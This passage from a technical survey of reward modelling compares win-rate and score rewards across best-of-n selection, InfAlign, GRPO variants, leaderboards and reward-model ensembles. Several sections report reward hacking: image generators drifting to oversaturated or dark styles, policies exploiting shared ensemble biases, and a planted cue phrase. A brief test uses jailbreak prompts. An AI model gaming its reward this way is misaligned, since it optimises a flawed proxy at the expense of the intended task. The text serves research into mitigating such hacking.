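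| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, trained on both parts | Accuracy, trained on differences only | Gain in average rating of kept responses from training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 73.4% | 74.2% | 0.095 |
| 1.7 billion | 75.3% | 76.1% | 0.118 |

Training on differences alone gave the highest accuracy within prompts, but those models kept lower-rated responses. A third set of models was trained on average ratings shuffled between prompts. At the larger size, the responses they kept were rated 0.111 points lower than those kept by the models trained on the correct averages. The benefit therefore came from the correct averages rather than merely from adding a second part to the loss.

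Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also removed prompt-level information from the scores of six existing reward models by subtracting the average score of 12 newly generated responses to the same prompt. This preserves the order within every prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the kept responses for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. For the model with the largest drop, it replaced half of the kept responses, which had an average rating of 3.31, with responses that averaged 2.65. This eliminated about three quarters of that model's advantage over random selection. The model's offsets therefore contained useful information, even though it was trained on comparisons with a loss that did not require this.

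How useful this information is depends on the ratings. Differences between prompts account for 26% of the variation in ratings in HelpSteer, but almost none in a later dataset, HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, they still account for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Someone filtering HelpSteer2 for high ratings would therefore have little reason to trust differences in the models' scores between prompts.

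Keeping the highest-rated responses also favours prompts that most language models answer well. A developer who wants training examples for hard prompts may prefer to keep the best few responses to each prompt, which can be done by ranking them by win probability within that prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski have not yet shown that fine-tuning on the responses they select improves a language model. They detected no difference in a preliminary comparison.

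### Leaderboards built on pairwise votes

Public leaderboards rank language models across prompts. On LM Arena, a user submits a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for one. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry score that each model gets from these votes a latent skill score. Prompt offsets don't matter, because every vote compares responses to the same prompt. However, giving each model a single skill score means assuming that its chance of beating another model doesn't depend on the user or the type of prompt.

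As with responses, the scores rank models in the same order as expected win probability if every pair of models meets equally often. *RankJudge* (2026) also notes this property in its ranking of language-model judges. LM Arena shows some pairs more often than others, so it weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often it selects that pair.

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, object that this treats all votes as coming from one average person. In their example with six models, *a* to *f*, 60% of users in one population rank the models from *a* to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A second population has ten equal groups of users with varied rankings, and every group's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Every pair of models splits 60 to 40 in both populations, so both produce the same leaderboard, with *a*, *b* and *c* at the top. Every user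 in the second population will find their favourite among those three, but 40% of users in the first will find only the three models they like least.

Ranking by mean utility might not help. If each user's utilities in the first population are evenly spaced over the same range, *a*, *b* and *c* also have the highest means. The problem comes from ranking each model by its own average, regardless of which users the higher-ranked models already serve.

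Haghtalab and colleagues propose local stability, which requires that, for every $k$, no model outside the top $k$ is preferred to all of the top $k$ by more than $1/k$ of users. In the first population, 40% prefer *f* to all of the top three, which exceeds the limit of one third. Their algorithm fills the list in rounds, each time adding models for users whom the earlier choices served poorly. Each user must answer a number of questions that grows with $k$, and the algorithm must choose those questions adaptively, so it can't run on votes that a site has already collected.

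The proven guarantee is also weak for short lists. It limits the share of dissatisfied users to about $16/k$ for a single group of $k$ models, so it rules nothing out until $k$ exceeds 16. For a full ranking, the limit is several times looser.

The algorithm did much better in a simulation based on LM Arena data. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models and simulated users in 20 groups, one for each major category of prompt, with preferences centred on that category's ranking. When users within a group had very similar preferences, the Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five. With more varied preferences, it violated local stability only for the top five, and with the most varied preferences, it never did. The algorithm's rankings satisfied local stability every time. These results show that violations are plausible, but not that they affect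 LM Arena's actual users, whose full rankings nobody has observed. The simulation also gives each user one fixed ranking of the models, whereas a real user may prefer one model for coding and another for writing.

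## Using win rates as the training reward

Replacing each score with its win probability changes what a language model learns in training, even though best-of-n with one reward model and one prompt returns the same response either way. How much training raises or lowers a response's probability depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

If one response's reward exceeds another's by $d$, training with a KL penalty of strength $\gamma$ multiplies its probability relative to the other's by $e^{d/\gamma}$. The table shows the result for the four responses with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, assuming the reference policy generates each 25% of the time and $\gamma = 0.25$.

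| Score | Trained on the score | Trained on 10 × the score | Trained on win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 56% | 99.97% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.03% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 11% | about 0 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 8% | about 0 | 3% |

Multiplying the scores by 10 makes the trained policy write that response almost every time. Training on win probability instead produces the results in the last column, whether or not the scores are multiplied.

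A developer could cancel a change of scale by changing $\gamma$ only if the scale were the same for every prompt. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and percentile varied across prompts. With raw rewards, a single value of $\gamma$ can therefore change the policy a lot on some prompts and very little on others. If no two responses share a score, percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so the same $\gamma$ has the same effect on each.

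### Maximising win rate against the reference policy

InfAlign (Balashankar et al.) trains on the calibrated reward, which is the probability that a response beats one sampled from the reference policy. The average of this reward over the trained policy's responses is that policy's win rate, so maximising the average reward with a KL penalty is the same as maximising win rate with that penalty.

The result can be calculated without knowing anything about the responses. If $u$ is a response's percentile under the reference policy, the trained policy's density at $u$ is proportional to $e^{u/\gamma}$, and its win rate is

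$$\frac{1}{1-e^{-1/\gamma}} - \gamma.$$

For $\gamma = 0.25$, this gives a win rate of 77% and a KL divergence of 0.48.

Two earlier methods have closely related objectives. IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Balashankar and colleagues show that its objective is also win rate with a KL penalty. Best-of-n distillation trains a language model to write, in a single attempt, the kind of response that best-of-n would select, which corresponds to training on the logarithm of the calibrated reward. Best-of-n multiplies the density of a response at percentile $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, and training on $\log u$ multiplies it by $u^{1/\gamma}$, up to a constant factor. Both give the same distribution when $\gamma = 1/(n-1)$.

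The two rewards give nearly the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. At a win rate of 80%, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64, and a policy trained on the calibrated reward itself has a divergence of 0.62.

Some reward models produce scores that already include the logarithm. In the simplest case that Pukdee and colleagues studied, developers pair a best-of-N response with a fresh one, and the learned score is $(N-1)\log u$ plus a constant. Training on that raw score with $\gamma = 1$ therefore reproduces best-of-N exactly, without calibration.

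All these calculations use the reward model's win rates, but people's preferences can be much more divided. In the college-admissions example, suppose the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often. If a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, B's calibrated reward is 0.83 and A's is 0.17, because the reward model ranks B first and A last. Among users, the win probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. With $\gamma = 0.25$, training on the calibrated reward makes B about 14 times as likely as A, while training on the users' win probabilities makes it about 5 times as likely. Calibrating a score that already combines the annotators' preferences can therefore make a minority's favourite less likely than training on their actual win probabilities would.

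### Training a model for use with best-of-n

If the developer plans to use best-of-n after training, the ordinary win rate is the wrong target. What counts then is how often the best of n responses from the trained policy beats the best of n from the reference policy. Balashankar and colleagues prove that some transformation of the reward always leads to the best policy for such a target. For best-of-n, the transformed reward at percentile $u$ is

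$$\Phi(u) = -n^2 \int_u^1 F(v)^{n-1}\, v^{n-1}\, dv,$$

where $F(v)$ is the chance that a response from the trained policy falls below the reference policy's percentile $v$. The reward depends on the trained policy and the trained policy depends on the reward, so Balashankar and colleagues compute each from the other repeatedly until both settle. For $n = 1$, the formula gives the calibrated reward minus 1.

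If the trained policy starts as the reference policy, then $F(v) = v$ at the first step, and the reward for $n = 4$ is $-\tfrac{16}{7}(1-u^7)$. Improving a response from the 20th to the 40th percentile adds 0.004 to its reward, while improving one from the 80th to the 100th adds 1.81. A response at the 40th percentile is very rarely the best of four, so improving it hardly affects what the user sees.

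In practice, Balashankar and colleagues use a simpler reward, $e^{tu}$. They can compare transformations and choose $t$ by calculation, without training anything, because percentiles have the same distribution for every language model. Setting $t = 5$ works well for best-of-2, and $t = 10$ works well for best-of-4. For safety, they consider the opposite case, in which an attacker samples $n$ responses and uses the most harmful one. For this case they use $-e^{-10u}$, which is steep at low percentiles and almost flat at the top.

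They tested these rewards on the PaLM 2 S language model, with data on helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries of Reddit posts, and scored the results with a larger reward model. They estimated each percentile from 100 reference responses, and the exponential magnifies the sampling error. With $t = 10$, overestimating a percentile by 2 points raises the reward by about 22%.

| Use after training | Task | Result of InfAlign against the best alternative |
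|---|---|---|
| One response | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Higher win rate at the same KL divergence |
| One response | Summaries | About equal |
| Best of 4 | Helpfulness | Up to 3% higher win rate |
| Best of 4 | Summaries | Up to 8% higher win rate |
| Worst of 4 | Harmlessness | Up to 5% higher win rate |

The alternatives included IPO, two versions of best-of-n distillation and training on raw rewards. On helpfulness, the policy trained on calibrated rewards had both the highest win rate and the highest average raw score from the judge. But the judge's preferences matched human preferences only 76% to 78% of the time, so it may have missed or exaggerated differences of a few percent.

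Balashankar and colleagues also claim that calibration reduces reward hacking. They added a false cue to the start of every preferred response in the training data, using "Sure" for the helpfulness data and a stock refusal for the harmlessness data. They then tested reward models on pairs in which the worse response began with the cue. The calibrated models chose the better response more often than the uncalibrated ones.

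Calibration itself cannot easily explain this result. It never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so a model that prefers the worse response before calibration can't prefer the better one afterwards. Ties may account for some of the difference. Two responses that beat all the sampled opponents get the same estimated percentile, and a tie may count as half right where the raw scores were wrong. The calibrated models may also have learned something different in training. The test measured the accuracy of reward models without training a language model on them, so it doesn't show that a policy would exploit the planted phrase less.

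### Counting wins within a sampled group

Other methods take the opponents from the policy that is being trained. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that samples $G$ responses to a prompt from the current policy, scores them and compares each score with the others. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

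Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Adding a constant to all the scores in a group, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change any advantage, so GRPO already removes the differences in offset and scale between prompts that InfAlign removes by calibration. This may be why the two methods achieved similar ordinary win rates when Balashankar and colleagues gave each method 100 responses per prompt, although InfAlign did better on best-of-4.

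In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train image generators using win rates instead of scores. A pairwise judge compares every pair of images in the group, and the share of comparisons an image wins replaces its score in the advantage formula.

Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent a form of reward hacking. When they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev to maximise scores from a reward model called HPSv2, the scores kept rising, but from about step 160 the colours became badly oversaturated. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. They attribute these problems to "illusory advantage". Similar images get nearly identical scores, so the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large advantages. Win rates are spread between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is much larger.

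### Why a larger spread is not enough

A simple calculation shows that this explanation is incomplete. Suppose four images score 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704. Their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with a standard deviation more than 300 times as large. Yet the advantages are the same:

| | First image | Second image | Third image | Fourth image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from scores | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
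| Advantage from win rates | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

Wang and colleagues derive that the update size is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. But it is also proportional to the gaps between the scores, which shrink at the same rate as the standard deviation, so the two effects cancel. Some versions of GRPO add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This reduces the advantages of tightly clustered scores, which is the opposite of the problem Wang and colleagues describe.

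Win rates make a difference only when the scores are unevenly spaced. If the fourth image scores 0.750 instead of 0.704, the advantages become:

| | First image | Second image | Third image | Fourth image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from scores | −0.63 | −0.58 | −0.53 | 1.73 |
| Advantage from win rates | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

Using the scores as the reward treats the fourth image as a success and the other three as almost equal failures. Using win rates limits the fourth image's lead and makes the third image more likely instead of less. This helps if 0.750 is a mistake by the reward model, but discards useful information if the fourth image really is far better.

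Trivial differences can still cause large updates when win rates are the reward. If a judge ranks eight images consistently and without ties, the advantages run from −1.53 to 1.53, however little the images differ. If the judge guesses at random, the win rates are closer together, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 instead of 0.33. Dividing by this smaller standard deviation scales the random differences up to the same overall size as real ones.

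### Separating the win rate from the judge

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt, and tested it on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, and the older GenEval. Both measure how well images match their prompts. Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward scores, but it also used a different reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, which compares pairs. To isolate the effect of using win rates, they trained another version in which UnifiedReward still scored each image, but the scores only determined which image won each comparison.

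| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Switching from scores to win rates with the same reward model added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, about 12% of the total gain of 5.84. On GenEval, it added 0.85 points, about 26% of the total gain of 3.25. The rest of the improvement came with the pairwise judge, which compares two images directly and may detect differences that don't show up when each image is scored separately.

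Even so, Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor. Their main evidence is sample images in which training on win rates from UnifiedReward scores greatly reduced the dark style. This is consistent with the calculation above if darker images had unusually high scores, because win rates would have limited their advantage. But they don't report how the scores were spaced in those groups, and sample images are weaker evidence than a measured rate of reward hacking.

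The results with the pairwise judge are more robust. Randomly reversing 10% of its verdicts during training lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the score-based methods. Comparing all pairs raised the time for computing rewards in each training step from 3 to 7 seconds with eight images, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded UniGenBench, and it agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 sampled judgments.

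### Tournaments instead of all pairs

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer comparisons. It trains a language model to write research reports using web search, a task with no reference answers to check against. The model writes eight reports for each query. In the simplest version, a judge compares them in random pairs, and each winner gets a point and advances until one remains. The tournament runs several times with new pairings, and each report's total points, rescaled to between 0 and 1, become its reward. Another version puts the reports in groups of four, and two from each group advance.

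Tournament points are not win rates, even when the judge never makes a mistake. The best of eight reports wins all three of its rounds, while the second-best collects points only until it meets the best. Its average is 1.43 points, less than half as many, although it would win six of its seven comparisons. These are the resulting GRPO advantages for the four best reports, averaging the points over all possible pairings:

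| Reward | Best | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over all pairs | 1.53 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Tournament points | 2.32 | 0.61 | 0.14 | −0.21 |

The tournament concentrates the reward on the best response, much as InfAlign's exponential transformation does for best-of-n. A difference in results between the two methods may therefore come from this steeper reward and not only from how the judge compares responses.

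Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each reward and measured the quality of its reports on Deep Research Bench. For absolute scoring, the judge gave each report either one overall score or a score for each criterion. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises each criterion's scores separately. The researchers also tried ten tournament designs, which differed in group size and number of repetitions.

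| Training reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, one overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, score per criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| GDPO, score per criterion | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, average of ten designs | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournament, best of ten designs | 52.3 | 55.1 |

Win rates clearly beat absolute scores after one epoch, but after two epochs GDPO scored about the same as win rates. Yang and colleagues claim that tournaments beat the strongest alternative, win rates over all pairs, by 4.52 points. GDPO scored slightly higher than that alternative, and tournaments beat it by 4.38 points.

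Both figures use the best of ten designs, chosen by benchmark score, whereas the win-rate method was tried only once. The average design beat the win-rate method by about 1 point, and four of the ten did worse than it after two epochs. The ranking of the designs was also unstable. The best design after the first epoch fell from 52.3 to 47.8 in the second, and the eventual winner had been the worst of the ten after the first. Yang and colleagues trained each design once, so random variation between training runs could account for much of this. The language model that judged the training comparisons also graded the benchmark, which may have favoured policies that had learned to match its preferences.

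The reduction in computation is clearer. With three repetitions, the binary tournament made 21 judge calls per query and training took 68 hours, compared with 28 calls and 89 hours for all pairs. With four repetitions, the tournament also made 28 calls per query. The two methods then had almost equal scores after one epoch (46.33 and 46.25), but the tournament led by 4.5 points after two.

### A reward with a constant average

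Yang and colleagues warn that the tournament reward cannot show whether training is working, because the opponents change along with the policy. When the reward is the win rate within a group, its average never changes. Each comparison adds one point to the group's total, so the win rates of $G$ responses always add up to $G/2$ and average one half, however good or bad the responses are.

If one takes the objective to be the average reward of the group, then no policy is better than any other, and the true gradient of the objective is zero. Yet GRPO still changes the policy. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what it does instead. They separate two effects of including a response $y$ in a group. One is the reward that $y$ itself can expect, $\text{own}(y)$. The other is the total reward that the rest of the group can expect,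 $\text{ext}(y)$. They prove that GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, favours responses according to

$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y),$$

whereas the gradient of the group's average reward would use $\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y)$. The minus sign arises because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which includes the rewards of the other responses. Anything that raises those rewards therefore counts against $y$.

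For win rates, $\text{own}(y)$ is the probability $W_\pi(y)$ that $y$ beats a fresh response from the current policy $\pi$. Since the total is fixed, $\text{ext}(y) = G/2 - W_\pi(y)$. The gradient of the average reward then depends on a constant, so it vanishes, while GRPO's expression becomes

$$\frac{G}{G-1}\,W_\pi(y) + \text{constant}.$$

GRPO therefore makes responses more likely if they tend to beat what the policy currently writes. Moving in this direction would also raise the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy, so the method does something sensible even though its stated average reward can't rise.

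The factor $G/(G-1)$ doesn't affect the direction when win rates are the only reward. The group mean is always one half, so subtracting it is the same as subtracting any other constant. The factor matters when a developer adds another reward, such as one for following a required format. With eight responses, the win-rate term then has about 14% more than its nominal weight, before any division by the standard deviation.

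Gao and colleagues regard the minus sign as a defect in most cases, such as when developers reward a group for containing varied answers. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, follows the gradient of the group's average reward. It would be useless for win rates, because its expected update would be zero. A developer who uses win rates wants each response to do well against the others, and GRPO's update already favors responses that do.

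The policy in effect plays a game against copies of itself, and Gao and colleagues show that training can converge only where the first-order condition for a symmetric equilibrium holds. When a single reward model decides every comparison and no two responses tie, the equilibrium is to always give the response with the highest score. Without a KL penalty, training on win rates therefore has the same ideal end point as training on the scores themselves. If the reward model gives its highest score to an oversaturated image, converting scores to win rates can change how quickly the policy learns to produce that image, but the ideal end point is still to produce it.

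A pairwise judge can also have cyclic preferences. In the earlier example, red beats green 60% of the time, green beats blue 60% of the time and blue beats red 70% of the time. If the policy writes all three equally often, blue has the highest win rate, 0.53, so training favours blue. If the policy comes to write blue 80% of the time and the others 10% each, green has the highest win rate, 0.57, so training favours green instead. The average reward is one half throughout. Gao and colleagues prove that, in general, such updates do not follow the gradient of any fixed objective, so training may not steadily improve any single quantity. Munos and colleagues try to prevent this circling by blending the reference policy into the opponent.

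Gao and colleagues confirmed their formulas for constant-sum rewards by exact calculation on small sets of answers. The theory also closely predicted how concentrated the trained policies became in their language model experiments, but those used rewards for diversity and for matching a target distribution, not win rates. It has not been tested on Pref-GRPO or Tournament-GRPO, which both divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, a step the basic formula leaves out. This division doesn't change the direction of the update if a judge ranks every group consistently and without ties, because the standard deviation is then the same for every group.

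InfAlign avoids the constant average by keeping the reference policy as the opponent, which also keeps the objective fixed. Its average reward starts at one half and rises as the policy improves, so a developer can follow it during training. Once the policy has greatly improved, however, the rewards separate responses less well, as with any comparison against the reference policy.

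## Outliers, faulty scores and rare severe harm

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. All five give the sound response a 3. Four give the poor response a 1, but a bug makes the fifth add 100 points, for a score of 101. The bug raises the poor response's mean reward from 1 to 21, far above the sound response's 3, but raises its win probability against the sound response only from 0 to 0.2.

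An error of size $e$ in a context with weight $w_c$ changes a candidate's mean reward by $w_c e$, which is unbounded. It changes the candidate's win probability by at most $w_c$, because at most it turns every loss in that context into a win. In the example, an error of a million points would affect the win probability no more than an error of 3.

Hard wins are also unaffected by any distortion that keeps a model's scores in the same order. If one model outputs $e^r$ instead of $r$, scores of 2, 4 and 6 become about 7, 55 and 403. The mean then depends mostly on that model, but the candidates' wins and losses under it stay the same.

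Even with a limit of 0.2, one faulty model out of five can change which candidate the user receives, because the leading candidates in a large batch may have nearly equal win probabilities.

### Errors that the models share

Neither criterion helps when all the reward models make the same ordering error. If all five score a long, empty answer above a short, correct one, the long answer has the higher mean and wins every comparison.

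Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve when errors overlap. If each of $J$ models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is $0.6\sigma^2$, the same as for about 1.7 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot reduce the variance below that of two independent models.

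Agreement between the models doesn't rule out a shared error. If every model overrates flattering responses by 1 point, the scores are the same as those accurate models would give if the responses really were 1 point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the two cases cannot be distinguished from the scores without outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. Win probabilities have the same limitation because they are calculated from those scores.

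Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this overlap in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time. Ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs were less prone to reward hacking than ensembles whose members shared a run.

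Some failures persisted in every ensemble. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote ones that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. In 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* reported a similar limit when the training reward was the average judgment of four language models. Accuracy on school mathematics rose at first and then fell, while the average reward kept rising.

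### Near-ties

Counting wins gives a lead of 0.01 the same weight as a lead of 5, so random noise can outweigh a real difference. Suppose one of five models correctly scores response P 5 points above Q. The other four detect no difference, and noise puts either response ahead by 0.01. P's mean is always about 1 point higher, but Q wins in most of the five models if noise puts it ahead in at least three of the four, which happens 31% of the time.

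Soft wins avoid this problem as long as the scale of the scores is not too large. A lead of 0.01 then counts as 0.5025 of a win, so the four models that score the candidates almost equally have little effect on the result, and P ranks higher. A developer who prefers hard wins could treat any gap below a threshold as a tie, but the threshold has to suit each model's scale.

### Comparisons of ways to combine scores

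No published experiment appears to compare mean reward with expected win probability on the same ensemble of reward models while holding everything else fixed. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, but no rule based on ranks. They found that the minimum performed worse than the others.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had to change the training to make the median and the minimum meaningful. Each reward model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. This doesn't change the order of responses by mean reward or by wins, but it can change their order by minimum. Suppose two models score X at 4 and 1, and Y at 2 and 2. Y has the higher minimum. If the second model adds 5 to both responses, the minimums become 4 for X and 2 for Y, so X now ranks higher. To prevent this, they added a small penalty that keeps the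 two scores in each training pair centred on zero.

Some related experiments vary how much the size of a score counts:

- *PaTaRM* (2025) combines repeated judgments from one reward model, either by averaging scores or by majority vote. Averaging gave clear gains with as few as eight judgments, while voting improved more steadily but less sharply.
- *Grounding the Score* (2026) scores each step of a solution and picks the best of eight solutions. Counting the correct steps generally gave results close to those of a geometric mean, which also uses the size of each score.
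- *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) scores responses on separate criteria. With Mistral-7B, reducing the graded scores to pass or fail cut the share of pairs in the correct order from 93.5% to 74.1% on one dataset. With a larger Qwen model, the share fell only from 96.9% to 91.0%.

Pass-or-fail scores discard more information than win counts because all passing responses tie. The last result therefore probably overstates the disadvantage of counting wins.

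*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question. It used nine reward models to choose training images for inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. HPSv2 favoured bright, vivid images and PickScore favoured plainer ones, and an ensemble can partly cancel such opposite biases. A simple ensemble reduced reward hacking, and a version that calibrated the models against each other reduced it further. But the calibrated version also used the loss from IPO, the method that maximises win rate with a KL penalty, so the way of combining scores may not account for all of the improvement. In the Pref-GRPO experiments, which kept the reward model fixed, switching from scores to win rates added less than a point, though with only one model.

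### When one context reports a catastrophe

The limit that protects the win score from a faulty model also makes the score insensitive to rare, severe harm. If one context in a hundred gives a candidate a catastrophic score, its win probability can fall by at most 0.01, however low that score is. A response at the 80th percentile in 99 contexts and last in the other has a win probability of 0.792, so it still ranks above a response at the 79th percentile in every context. The mean, by contrast, falls further the lower the catastrophic score is.

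A score of −1000 from a single source could be a bug or an accurate warning, and neither criterion distinguishes the two. To judge which is more likely, developers need to know what the contexts represent. Several reward models trained to measure the same thing should roughly agree, so an isolated extreme score is more likely to be an error. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores measure different things, so an extreme score on one may be the most important information available.

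Putting scores on a common scale can also hide severity. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing responses when evaluators disagree, subtracts each scorer's average for the prompt and divides by its standard deviation. An extreme score increases that standard deviation, so with one score for each of $K$ candidates, no standardised score can be further from zero than $(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, which is 3.75 for 16 candidates. A score of −1000 and a score of −1,000,000 could therefore both become about −3.75. Afrin and Shihab instead estimate each judge's average and spread on separate data, so an extreme score remains extreme. They also caution that converting scores to ranks isn't enough to make adding them across judges meaningful.

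### Quantiles, pessimistic scores and constraints

Three common remedies give more weight to bad results. Lower-quantile ranking orders responses by a low percentile of their scores across contexts, such as the 1st. A pessimistic score subtracts a penalty for uncertainty or disagreement from the mean. A hard constraint rejects every response that falls below a fixed threshold and ranks the rest as usual.

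The remedies can select different responses, as in this example with 100 contexts. The risky response scores 8 in 99 contexts and −1000 in the other. The uneven response scores 7 in 90 contexts, including the one where the risky response fails, and 1 in the other ten. The steady response always scores 5.

| Rule | Risky | Uneven | Steady | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability against the other two | 0.990 | 0.455 | 0.055 | Risky |
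| Mean | −2.1 | 6.4 | 5 | Uneven |
| 5th percentile | 8 | 1 | 5 | Risky |
| Lowest score | −1000 | 1 | 5 | Steady |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −102.4 | 4.6 | 5 | Steady |
| Highest mean with no score below 0 | Rejected | 6.4 | 5 | Uneven |

Ranking by the 5th percentile misses the catastrophe because it occurs in only 1% of contexts. Ranking by the lowest score catches it but also rejects the uneven response, which is never dangerous. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean has the same drawback, since it penalises harmless variation as well as harm. When scores are normally distributed, the 1st percentile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so quantiles and pessimistic scores can be the same rule.

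The constraint avoids the risky response without penalising the uneven one, but it needs a meaningful threshold. It also rejects any response that is flagged in even one context. If each of 100 contexts has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the constraint rejects 87% of sound responses. It is more practical with one or two carefully tested detectors for specific harms than with a large ensemble of general reward models.

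### Mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data

In 2023, in an early test of lower quantiles, Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a reward model on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite objective so that the prompts would not reveal which objective was used.

They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with a harmful request. Each pair contained one safe and one unsafe response. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

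| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

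The last four rows use distributional preference learning. The categorical version assigns probabilities to ten possible utilities between 0 and 1. Ranking by the 0.01 quantile cut the share of pairs in which the unsafe response ranked higher from 32.1% (60 pairs) to 13.4% (25 pairs), without reducing helpfulness accuracy. The quantile helps because an unsafe but useful answer scores high on helpfulness and low on safety, which gives it a wide distribution and a low 0.01 quantile.

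Both distributional models did worse than the standard one before the change, so part of this gain only made up for that deficit. Compared with the standard model trained on both kinds of data, the best version cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4% and lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 points. The conditions also favoured a quantile, because about half of the comparisons were about harmlessness. A harm that affected one comparison in a thousand might not change the 0.01 quantile. The experiment didn't include training a chatbot with any of these reward models, so it shows only which responses they scored higher.

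### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A more recent pessimistic method needs only one reward model. Its penalty depends on how unusual a response looks to that model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network predicts poorly when a response is unlike those it was trained on, so they use its squared error $\alpha(x,y)$ as a measure of uncertainty and select the response with the highest value of

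$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y).$$

This penalty lowers the scores of individual responses, whereas the cautious best-of-n algorithm of Huang and colleagues limits how far selection can shift the whole distribution of responses.

Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 responses per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with the OASST reward model. They trained the penalty only on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and tested it on those, the harder MATH-500 problems and the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

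| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

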